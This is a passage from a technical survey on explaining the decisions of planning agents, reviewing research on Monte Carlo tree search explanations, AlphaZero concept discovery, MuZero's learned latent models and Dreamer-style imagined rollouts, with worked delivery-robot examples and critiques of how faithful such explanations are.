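*Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) explains the decisions of a public-transport planning system. When a passenger requests a trip, the system uses tree search to decide which vehicle to send, and its simulations include further requests that may come in later. The explanations are for dispatchers, who may know nothing about search algorithms.

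The dispatcher fills in a question template, such as whether a passenger will arrive too late. The program translates the question into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For this question, the formula is AG (estimated time ≤ requested time + allowance), where "A" means "on every path through the tree" and "G" means "at every point along the path". The program checks the formula throughout the tree, records each violation, and inserts the results into a prewritten text.

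If the dispatcher asks why the planner didn't send vehicle 2, the program first checks whether sending it would break a firm rule, such as the vehicle's capacity limit, and then whether it would cause delays. If the search barely examined vehicle 2, the dispatcher can ask for more detail, and the program runs extra simulations from that branch.

In one sample answer, based on about 150 simulated futures, the passenger may be late, with an average delay of 23 minutes and a range of 19 to 27. Its last sentence gives the share of cases in which the vehicle misses the requested time, about 10%. The program averages only the late arrivals, so the average delay across all the futures is just over 2 minutes if the rest count as on time. A dispatcher who read quickly could mistake 23 minutes for the forecast. The 10% also isn't quite the probability of a late arrival, because tree search examines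 promising futures more often than others.

In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) wanted to avoid writing new templates and formulas for every task. They gave a language model the user's question and the relevant statistics from the saved tree, and had it write the answer. They tested this on FrozenLake, a task where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Of 21 answers, 15 mentioned all the facts the researchers were checking for.

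Their sample answer shows how much such a check can miss. Asked why the agent moved left, the language model answered that "left" had the highest average value of any move. It compared "left" only with "down" and "right" and omitted the remaining option, as Lu and colleagues point out. It also put the risk of moving down at 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so if the 34.1% figure is correct, the agent chose the riskier of the two.

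### Recording more during the search

Programmers often add enhancements to tree search to make it play better, and many of these collect extra statistics. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses these statistics in explanations. Their program works in a system with over 1,400 games and needs no knowledge of any particular game.

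One enhancement records a move's average result across all simulations, regardless of the position. Another records the average for pairs of consecutive moves, which shows how well a move works as a reply. In a game of Breakthrough, the chosen move had a poor overall average but was by far the best reply to the previous move. The program can use these averages to explain to a learner that the move is good in this position but not in general. A third enhancement proves that some positions are certain wins or losses, so the program can distinguish a proven win from a position it only estimates to be good.

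In one example from Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program had 221 moves to choose from. It estimated a 55% chance of winning with the move it played, but 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one at 100%. The explanation attributes the choice to an extra statistic, which was slightly worse for the 100% move.

The explanation also describes 89 of the moves as highly likely wins, which is hard to believe in a position it calls balanced. The program ran 4,671 simulations and used 1,111 of them on the chosen move, leaving an average of about 16 for each of the others. Some of the 100% estimates probably came from just a few lucky simulations. The explanation doesn't give the number of simulations behind each estimate, so a reader could easily conclude that the program had passed up a certain win.

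Kowalski and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, without a user study. They note that enhancements often change the algorithm's behaviour drastically, so adding one to improve an explanation may change the decision being explained.

### What users make of the explanations

An and colleagues asked 82 people, about 40% of whom knew nothing about Monte Carlo tree search, to judge explanations in five scenarios. The participants saw the written explanations, a map of vehicles and passengers, and a picture of the search tree. In every scenario, they rated the written explanations highest for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging the planner's reliability. Both alternatives were pictures, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the temporal logic and how much from the plain English. The researchers also collected only opinions and didn't test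 what the participants had understood.

In *Explainable Search*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) found a good reason to be careful with such ratings. In a survey at Maastricht University, they asked 22 people about SameGame, a puzzle in which the player clears groups of coloured blocks and larger groups earn disproportionately more points. Eighteen of the 22 rated themselves as experts in AI.

They compared nine types of explanation. Some used statistics from the search, some described features of the board, such as the size of the groups, and some used both. They also varied whether the explanation covered only the move, compared it with its alternatives, or followed the likely sequence of moves after it. Participants rated each type from 1 to 5.

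Explanations based on the board averaged 3.79 for usefulness, compared with 2.47 for those based on search statistics. Explanations that gave only the move's own statistics scored lowest, at 2.05, and those that used both kinds of information to compare the move with its alternatives scored highest, at 4.00. But each type came with a different board position, which may account for some of these differences.

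The researchers also included a deceptive explanation, which gave bad features as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against another move. It scored 3.55 for understandability and 3.45 for usefulness, and four of the nine genuine types scored lower for usefulness. Sironi and colleagues suggest that its length made it seem thorough and distracted people from checking whether the reasons made sense.

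### Finding the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves

The methods above describe futures in terms that people supplied. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used the search tree to look for concepts that people don't already have.

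They assumed that AlphaZero often chooses one line of play over another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's latent state. If z is the list of activations for a position and v is a vector that stands for the concept, the dot product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present. The researchers compared the line that the search had chosen with several inferior lines that branched off at different depths, and looked for a vector for which v·z was higher along the chosen line at every step. If the plan was to avoid something, v·z had to be lower instead. Of the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero.

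In the layer where they found many of the concepts, each position has 16,384 activations, so a vector can easily separate a few lines of play by chance. The researchers therefore filtered the candidates in two steps. For each concept, they first took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet know it, trained that version on example positions, and checked whether it then chose the same moves as the full version in new ones. This removed the 97.6% of candidates that couldn't be taught this way. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because the vectors didn't fit AlphaZero's games consistently better than human games, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

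They tested the remaining concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero had calculated for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
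| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour looks pointless unless we know about a possible queen sacrifice several moves later. The sacrifice gives AlphaZero's side the better position if that pawn has advanced, but loses the game if it hasn't. As with the closed bridge that delivery robot A never saw, the reason for the detour is an event that may never happen.

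The study was small and had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from seeing AlphaZero's unusual ideas in general, which could have encouraged the grandmasters to look for surprising moves. A group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have helped separate this effect from that of learning the specific concepts.

Choosing the same move as AlphaZero also doesn't prove that a player has the same reason for it. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's pawn move but missed the queen manoeuvre that was part of the plan behind it. The grandmaster did not find the right move in a later puzzle for the same concept.

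It is also unclear how much AlphaZero relies on the new concepts. In the 2023 version, the researchers steered the network by amplifying vectors for known strategic themes, and it got better at puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that the method can find vectors that influence the network's choice of move. But the experiment covered only concepts that people had already labelled, and it measured the network's preferred move without search. Nobody has fully described the new concepts in words either. The grandmasters learned them from examples, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete.

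### How to tell whether an omission mattered

Any readable summary of five million positions leaves out almost all of them, and most of them had little effect on the choice. One way to check whether an omitted part mattered is to change it, run the search again and see whether the decision changes. Telling both delivery robots that the bridge was open was the same kind of test, and it exposed robot B's penalty.

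The prior in the chess example is a good candidate for this test. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the knight, bishop and pawn moves had values of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40 from the start. With the original priors, the selection rule would give them about 54, 42 and 4 of the 100 simulations, so the program would play the knight move. With equal priors, it would give them about 31, 52 and 17, and the program would play the bishop move. The prior would therefore decide the choice, and an explanation that left it out would be incomplete.

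We can test the importance of a particular reply in a similar way. One of Baier and Kaisers's tools lets the user specify how the opponent will answer a move. The program searches again on that assumption and compares the results. If the recommendation changes, the explanation should mention the reply. But removing replies one at a time can miss important ones. If the opponent has two good answers to a move, removing either leaves the other, and the move still fails.

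Even a complete copy of the final tree can leave out important information, because the tree normally stores a visit count and an average value for each action, but not the order in which the results came in. The bishop move's average of 0.55 over 30 simulations might have been steady throughout. Or the first 10 simulations might have averaged 0.80 and the last 20 only 0.425, because the search had found better replies for the opponent. In that case, the knight move, at 0.50, may well be the better choice. Baier and Kaisers list such changes during the search among the things their tools can't yet explain.

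Extra search can also produce reasons that the planner couldn't have used. When a dispatcher asks about a vehicle that the planner barely considered, An and colleagues' program answers using simulations it ran after the decision. These may show that the vehicle would have arrived late, which is a good reason not to send it, but the planner didn't have those results when it chose. A faithful explanation would give the number of simulations the vehicle had at the time and present the later findings separately.

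## MuZero: a learned model that need not resemble the world

AlphaZero's search tree is too large to read, but every entry in it is a chess position that a person could set up on a board. DeepMind gave AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, no rules, so it learns a world model from experience and runs the same kind of tree search inside that model. Each entry in MuZero's tree is a latent state, which is a list of numbers and not a board position. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes this as a search over learned latent dynamics instead of a known simulator. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

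### One simulated step

MuZero has three functions, which are all neural networks:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, (r¹, s¹) = g(s⁰, a¹).
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value, (p¹, v¹) = f(s¹).

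The small raised numbers count imagined steps.

Suppose delivery robot A worked this way, with a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting. At the depot, h turns the camera picture into s⁰. The search tries the action "drive to the bridge", which takes four minutes. g takes s⁰ and this action and calculates a reward of −4 and a new latent state s¹. f takes s¹ and calculates a value of −21 and the probabilities that the search uses as its prior. This simulation therefore contributes a value of −4 − 21 = −25 to the average for the bridge. The program looks further ahead by applying g to s¹ and a second action, and it never produces a picture of the bridge.

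The value of −21 is an average. Once at the bridge, the robot needs 6 more minutes if the bridge is open and 36 if it is closed, and A assigns these equal probability. But g is deterministic in the original MuZero, so it returns a single next state instead of separate ones for an open and a closed bridge. If the program then simulated the crossing, the predicted reward would again be about −21, although no real crossing takes 21 minutes.

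### What the training rewards

To train the three networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and runs the model forward along the actions that the agent really took, for K = 5 steps. It then adjusts the networks to reduce the following loss, given in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

l(θ) = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

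The first term compares the predicted reward with the observed reward u. The second compares the predicted value with z, which is the final result in board games and, in Atari, the sum of the next few rewards plus a value estimate from a later search. The third compares the predicted policy with π, the share of visits that the search gave to each action. The last term keeps the networks' weights, θ, small.

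No term in the training loss compares a prediction with an observation. The representation function h takes the screen as input, but the model doesn't have to predict the next screen or keep enough information to redraw the current one. According to the paper, the agent is free to invent its own internal rules, as long as they make its planning accurate.

### Two situations, one latent state

Suppose a crossing can take 36 minutes either because the bridge is closed and the robot waits for it to reopen, or because the bridge is open but jammed with football traffic. In both cases, the robot's best action is to stay in the queue. The rewards, values and policies are the same, so the model can use one latent state for both.

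The most specific answer a dispatcher can then get to "What did the robot think would happen at the bridge?" is "36 minutes in a queue". Answering "It expected a closure" or "It expected a traffic jam" would be unfaithful, because each adds a detail that the prediction didn't contain. The dispatcher also can't tell from the model whether the robot needs better reports on closures or on traffic.

Training allows this merging but doesn't require it. If a closure would also delay the trip home, the two situations would have different values, and training would push their latent states apart.

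Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea precise. Take a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number. Looking one step ahead from state s gives

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

where A is the action that π chooses, S′ is the state that follows, and E is the average over everything that might happen. A second model has its own version of this calculation, T̃_π. The two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if

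T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The models can make different predictions about what happens next as long as the calculation gives the same result. If one model predicts a closure and the other a jam, they are equivalent when the rewards match and every v in V assigns the same number to both situations.

Adding more policies and functions rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the same group studied a weaker condition, that each policy has the same value in the model as in reality. Many models can meet this condition even when Π contains every policy, and planning with any of them still gives an optimal policy. One such model, of a four-room grid where diagonal moves are impossible, produced simulated paths full of diagonal moves, but the errors balanced out and the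 values were correct. A user who saw those paths would conclude that the model was broken, even though planning with it gives an optimal policy.

That guarantee requires correct values for every deterministic policy. For MuZero, Grimm and colleagues could show only that a simplified version of its loss limits the error for a single policy, the one the agent follows while collecting data. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) looks for provable results about MuZero-style training in linear systems with random noise.

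### How accurate the learned model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measures how well the learned model predicts rewards for policies other than the agent's own. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on Atari Breakout.

They defined the value prediction error for a sequence of h actions as the difference between the rewards it really earns and the rewards the model predicts:

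| Σₖ₌₁ʰ γᵏ⁻¹ (uₜ₊ₖ − rᵏ) |.

Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for each step that the pole stays up. If a sequence earns 3 but the model predicts 8, the error is 5, ignoring discounting. He and colleagues calculated the error for a policy by averaging the differences over the sequences the policy might produce and then taking the absolute value, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel.

The first test used the agent's own policy and covered up to 10 steps ahead in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same distances as in training. The errors were close to zero over short distances but grew steadily with distance. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced its training data.

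To test the model on unfamiliar behaviour, they tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. This pattern held in all three games and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

They also paired models with policies from other stages of the same agent's training. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies, so a search using an early model could easily miss a better policy. The pattern was weaker in Breakout but clearer when they looked 50 steps ahead.

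They then tested how these errors affect planning. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random rollouts, so that the search depended only on the learned model. This search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned prior, the agent did modestly better with enough search than with the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but search never improved on the prior in Breakout.

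Jinke He and colleagues concluded that the prior keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is most accurate. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, they found that simulated sequences had smaller errors when the search used the prior.

MuZero rarely takes the actions it rejects, so their predicted rewards are often among the least accurate in the tree. This is a problem for contrastive explanations, which depend on the rejected option. Users of Baier and Kaisers's tools can ask for extra search, but this may not help. With AlphaZero, the extra simulations follow the real rules, but with MuZero they go further into the part of the model that has had the least training.

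Despite these results, MuZero's model can still be useful for planning. When search used the model together with the value network, it substantially improved the agents' play in all three games. In the original MuZero paper, the learned model did as well as the real rules in Go, even with 10 seconds of thinking per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations.

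### What the latent states contain

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) had already examined the latent states themselves, using MuZero trained on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The latent state had only four numbers, so a three-dimensional plot lost little information. The plot largely preserved the layout of the car's positions and speeds, even though training didn't require the model to represent either. It also grouped states with similar values. So a latent state can contain a recognisable description of the world, although nothing guarantees that it will.

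They then plotted one successful drive as two paths through the latent space. For the first path, they passed every real observation through h. For the second, they passed only the first observation through h and used g to predict the rest of the path from the same actions. The two paths should have overlapped, but they ran through different regions, and this happened repeatedly in other experiments.

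A probe trained only on latent states from real observations may give wrong results for the imagined states that make up a plan. Researchers would need to train and test it on imagined states too.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations, to examine the states in their agent's search tree. The agent was playing Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins. The tree included moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game was over. In one imagined line of play, Black won and White then completed a row of five as well, but White's row had no effect on the predicted value, which still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten imagined steps after the end of the game.

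The boards for these impossible positions were blurry, but the values, which the search uses, were sound. Someone who looked only at the boards might think that the program had misjudged who won.

Guei and colleagues also found a reason why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made little difference, but the errors stayed within limits. This did not always protect MuZero's play, which got worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman with thousands of simulations per move.

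### How much the search decides

Before using rollouts to explain an action, we should also check that the search affected that action. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained versions of MuZero that used full tree search for different purposes. They tested them on eight tasks, including Atari games, small-board Go and simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that an untrained agent gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

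| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To calculate training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

An agent that trained with search but then acted on its prior alone still reached 90.3%. Search after training was crucial in a few tasks, such as Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum), but added little in most. As with AlphaZero, much of the reason for an action may therefore come from searches done during training. A simple check is to compare the prior's top-ranked action with the action selected after search. If they are the same, the search may have made no difference.

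### What a rollout can explain

A MuZero rollout contains predicted rewards, values and probabilities for the next action. Together with the visit counts, these can show how the options compared, for example that the bridge scored −25 and the road −20.

Such an explanation can be faithful even if the prediction is wrong. If the model predicts 40 minutes for a bridge that would have taken 10, the false prediction is still why the robot took the road. But it would be a mistake to tell the dispatcher that the bridge would have taken 40 minutes.

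A rollout alone doesn't show which events the predicted numbers reflect. A reader can't use it to distinguish a road closure from a traffic jam if the model represents both the same way. Even if the model represents them differently, someone still has to work out how the latent state encodes the difference.

### Adding a decoder

One remedy is to train a decoder d together with the agent. The decoder turns a latent state s into a predicted observation ô = d(s), and an added loss term penalises differences between ô and the real observation. Giving "closed" and "jammed" the same latent state then increases the loss, because they look different.

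This doesn't seem to make agents play consistently worse. Guei and colleagues compared versions with and without a decoder:

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout (score) | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman (score) | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong (score) | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Hamrick and colleagues likewise found little change in final performance when they added an observation loss in five environments, though the agents usually learned faster early in training. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) found that such a loss helped on unfamiliar levels of 16 video games, raising the average score from 0.50 to 0.57. The loss gave no clear benefit when a robot arm had to do entirely new tasks.

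The drawbacks are mostly in the training. The network has to use capacity on details that don't affect the reward, and the losses can be hard to balance. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues had to give the decoder's loss a weight of 25 to get reasonably accurate pictures. Large weights occasionally made that loss spike, which seriously damaged both the play and the pictures, so they had to limit the size of the decoder's updates.

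Even then, the pictures can mislead. The Breakout decoder often left out the ball, even for the current frame, though the agent scored 359 and presumably tracked the ball somehow. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely raises the average error. Anand and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the worst pixel.

Training a decoder together with the agent also changes the agent's latent states, so the pictures explain the modified agent rather than the original MuZero. To examine an unmodified MuZero, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder without letting its errors change the agent. In the maze game Chaser, this decoder could recover the character's exact position in the current frame but not five steps ahead, while a decoder trained together with the agent could recover both. A separate decoder can't recover information missing from the agent's predicted states.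 If "closed" and "jammed" share a latent state, for example, it will draw the same picture for both.

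## Dreamer-style agents: showing users the future the agent predicts

A decoder is optional for MuZero but standard in Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and others have developed since 2019. Researchers can use the decoder to turn the futures a Dreamer agent's world model predicts into pictures, and several have tried using these pictures as explanations. But a standard Dreamer agent doesn't use predicted futures when it chooses an action.

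### How Dreamer learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, which learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. It consists of a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor, which is the policy. The latent state has two parts, a memory h of what has happened so far and a code z for the current picture. The world model's main parts work as follows:

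- The sequence model updates the memory from the previous latent state and action, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
- The encoder combines the memory with the new picture to produce zₜ.
- The dynamics predictor estimates zₜ from the memory alone, without the picture.
- The decoder redraws the picture from hₜ and zₜ, and other small networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Training on recorded experience makes the reconstructed images and predicted rewards more accurate, and brings the dynamics predictor's codes closer to the encoder's. A closed bridge and a jammed one are therefore unlikely to share a latent state, just as in a MuZero with a decoder.

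The world model can then run without pictures. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, the sequence model updates the memory, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. This cycle repeats for up to 16 steps, producing an imagined rollout. The critic learns from these rollouts to estimate value, and the actor learns to favour actions that turn out better than the critic estimated.

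The actor and critic take only latent states as input, not the decoder's images. In the original Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), the decoder served only to improve the latent states during training. Agents trained with it did best on most tasks, and predicting rewards alone was not enough.

### The rollout did not choose the action

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls Dreamer's approach "background planning" because the agent uses its world model to train the policy. PlaNet, an earlier agent with the same kind of world model, searched for a good sequence of actions each time it acted. Dreamer instead samples its action from the trained policy, "without lookahead", as Hafner and colleagues put it.

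The actor needs only h and z, so an engineer could delete the dynamics predictor, decoder, reward predictor and critic after training without changing how the agent chooses its actions. A rollout produced to explain an action therefore relies on parts that played no role in choosing it at that moment.

Suppose delivery robot A is a Dreamer agent. In training, half of its imagined bridge crossings took 40 minutes, so the actor learned to take the road. Engineers later retrain only the dynamics predictor, using a year of data in which the bridge was nearly always open. In a new rollout, the bridge route takes 10 minutes, but the robot still takes the road because its actor learned from the old rollouts, which the engineers probably didn't keep.

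Saved training rollouts would be better evidence, because they did shape the policy. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) decoded some of these rollouts for Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone. But a huge number of rollouts shape a policy, and it would be hard to tell which of them led to a particular action.

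A researcher could change the latent state to encode "open" instead of "closed" and generate a new rollout. If the rollout changes but the action doesn't, the predicted closure didn't cause the robot to stay on the road. If both change, the result is inconclusive, because the actor and the world model each take the latent state as input and may respond to it separately. A stronger test would be to retrain the actor in a world model where the bridge never closes. If the new actor takes the bridge, the imagined closures helped produce the original choice.

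### Why values don't reveal expected outcomes

Many agents learn only values and have no explicit world model. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that we can't, in general, work out afterwards which outcomes such an agent was trying to bring about.

In their example, an agent makes two moves. It first goes up or down, which earns nothing. From either place, it can then choose a move that earns 2 or one that earns 1. The best total is 2 whether the agent goes up or down, so the starting state has a value of 2. We can't tell from that value whether the agent expects to go up or down.

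The same problem can affect the value of a single action. A value of −25 for the bridge could come from equal chances of a 10-minute and a 40-minute trip, or from slow traffic that makes the trip certain to take 25 minutes.

Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training can produce such explanations. Their proof supports only the narrower claim that values alone don't determine the expected outcomes when several policies are equally good. An investigator may also have the policy, the network's activations or, with Dreamer, a world model.

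Running the policy forward in a simulator shows what the agent will do, but this may differ from what it learned to expect. When Yau and colleagues did this in Cart Pole, they got the same future every time, while the agent's learned expectations were spread over many states. They think this is because the agent received only rough categories of position and speed, so it could not distinguish its exact state.

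### Recording expectations during training

Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes while the agent learns its values. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ],

where a\* is the best-valued action in s′ and α sets the size of the update. Yau and colleagues add a "belief map" H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to pass through each combination of state and action from then on, with later visits discounted. Its update has the same form:

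H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α[ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ].

Here 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current combination and 0 everywhere else. If each combination has a fixed reward and both records start at zero, multiplying each combination's expected visits by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a) at every stage of training. This is because every update changes both records in the same proportions.

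For robot A, the belief map for the bridge would contain half a visit each to "crossing an open bridge" and "crossing a closed bridge". The rewards are −10 and −40, so weighting each by half a visit gives a total of −25. A robot that expected slow traffic would have the same total, but its map would contain one full visit to "crossing in slow traffic", so the dispatcher could tell the two robots apart.

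Yau and colleagues used belief maps to compare two blackjack agents, one well trained and one trained on a small, fixed set of recorded play. When the agents held 7 points and the dealer showed 5, the poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to eventually going over 21 after drawing a card than the well-trained agent's did. This explained why the poorly trained agent tended to stop drawing too early.

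For agents that store their values in a table, the proof is strong evidence that the maps are faithful to those values. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, which start from random numbers and need a second network to approximate the map. Yau and colleagues warn that the method could then produce a wrong account of an agent's intention. They did not test whether the maps help users.

Later papers break value estimates down by time step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) modifies the value estimator to predict each of the next N rewards separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, 2025) estimates the expected outcome at each future step for both chosen and rejected actions.

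An agent can expect an outcome without intending it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Suppose the delivery robot expects to splash pedestrians on the long road. The bridge wouldn't become more attractive to the robot if it were guaranteed to splash people there too, so it didn't intend the splashing. A belief map would list both the splashing and the delivery without showing which one the robot intended.

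### Showing the predicted future

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) describes a prototype that shows developers a Dreamer agent's imagined future as a series of pictures. The prototype starts from one or more recent steps and alternates between the policy and the world model, while estimating the reward and checking whether the agent has reached its goal.

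The pictures are only 64 pixels wide and somewhat blurred. A bigger problem is that the imagined world doesn't persist. If the agent imagines walking in a circle, the place it returns to may have changed, so the pictures would be a poor guide to a route through a maze.

Wenninghoff suggests that such pictures could help distinguish an agent with a long-term aim from one that only reacts. But a rollout can end at the goal in either case. A thermostat doesn't plan, but if we ran its simple rule inside a good model of a room, the rollout would end at the right temperature. The paper describes a user study as the next step, so it provides no evidence yet that the pictures improve understanding.

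*Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* (Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, 2025) instead compares the states, actions, rewards and values the agent predicted with the actual ones at each step, to find out which part of the agent was wrong. If the delivery robot predicted an open bridge and found it closed, the world model was wrong. If it correctly predicted a closed bridge but expected too small a penalty for the delay, the reward prediction was wrong. The paper demonstrates the method on several goal-oriented tasks.

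This kind of comparison can show that a prediction was wrong, which is useful for debugging, but it can't show that the wrong prediction caused the action. It also works only for the action the agent took, because there is no record of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) replace the pictures with text. Their program, Somniloquy, translates a 16-step imagined rollout into English before the agent acts. They trained the translator on descriptions that a rule-based program generated from the simulator's true state. To test it, they had the agent carry out the plan and compared the translation with a description of what happened. The match was consistently close in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and good but more variable in a household simulator.

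In this test, the agent carried out the imagined plan, so its later actions depended on the predicted states. A standard Dreamer agent instead chooses a new action after every observation.

Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that when a translation doesn't match what happens, they can't tell whether the world model or the translator was wrong. The score can also penalise a faithful translation. If the model predicts an open bridge and the bridge turns out to be closed, "I will cross the open bridge" is faithful to the prediction but scores badly.

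### Showing what the world should have looked like

A user who asks "Why didn't you do this instead?" may want to know what would have to change for the agent to do it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, try to answer this with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next one. They trained it on the same recorded experience as the Dreamer agent's ordinary model, but with the steps in reverse order and the rewards removed. To generate an explanation:

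1. The user names the action they wanted.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed.
3. The reverse world model takes that state and the action and generates a state that could have come before.
4. The decoder draws the generated state, which the user compares with the real one.

In the study, 70 people recruited online watched an agent try to make coffee in a modified version of Crafter, with odd ingredients such as lava so that common sense wouldn't help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and the agent failed or worked inefficiently. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from two lists of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and the 37 people in the explanation group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot.

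| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about the same time. The study is good evidence that the pictures helped people find what had changed, which is more useful to measure than ratings alone.

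However, Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in a single unchanging world so that it would fail when something changed. The generated pictures probably helped by showing participants roughly what that world looked like, so they could spot the difference. A screenshot from training might have worked just as well, but no group in the study saw one.

It is also unclear whether the agent would have taken the desired action in the generated states. The reverse model learns which states tended to come before a given action and result. The current policy may not choose that action in those states, because the recorded experience also includes actions by earlier versions of the policy. If both models were perfect and each outcome had only one possible cause, predicting one step forward and then one step back would return the agent's actual state.

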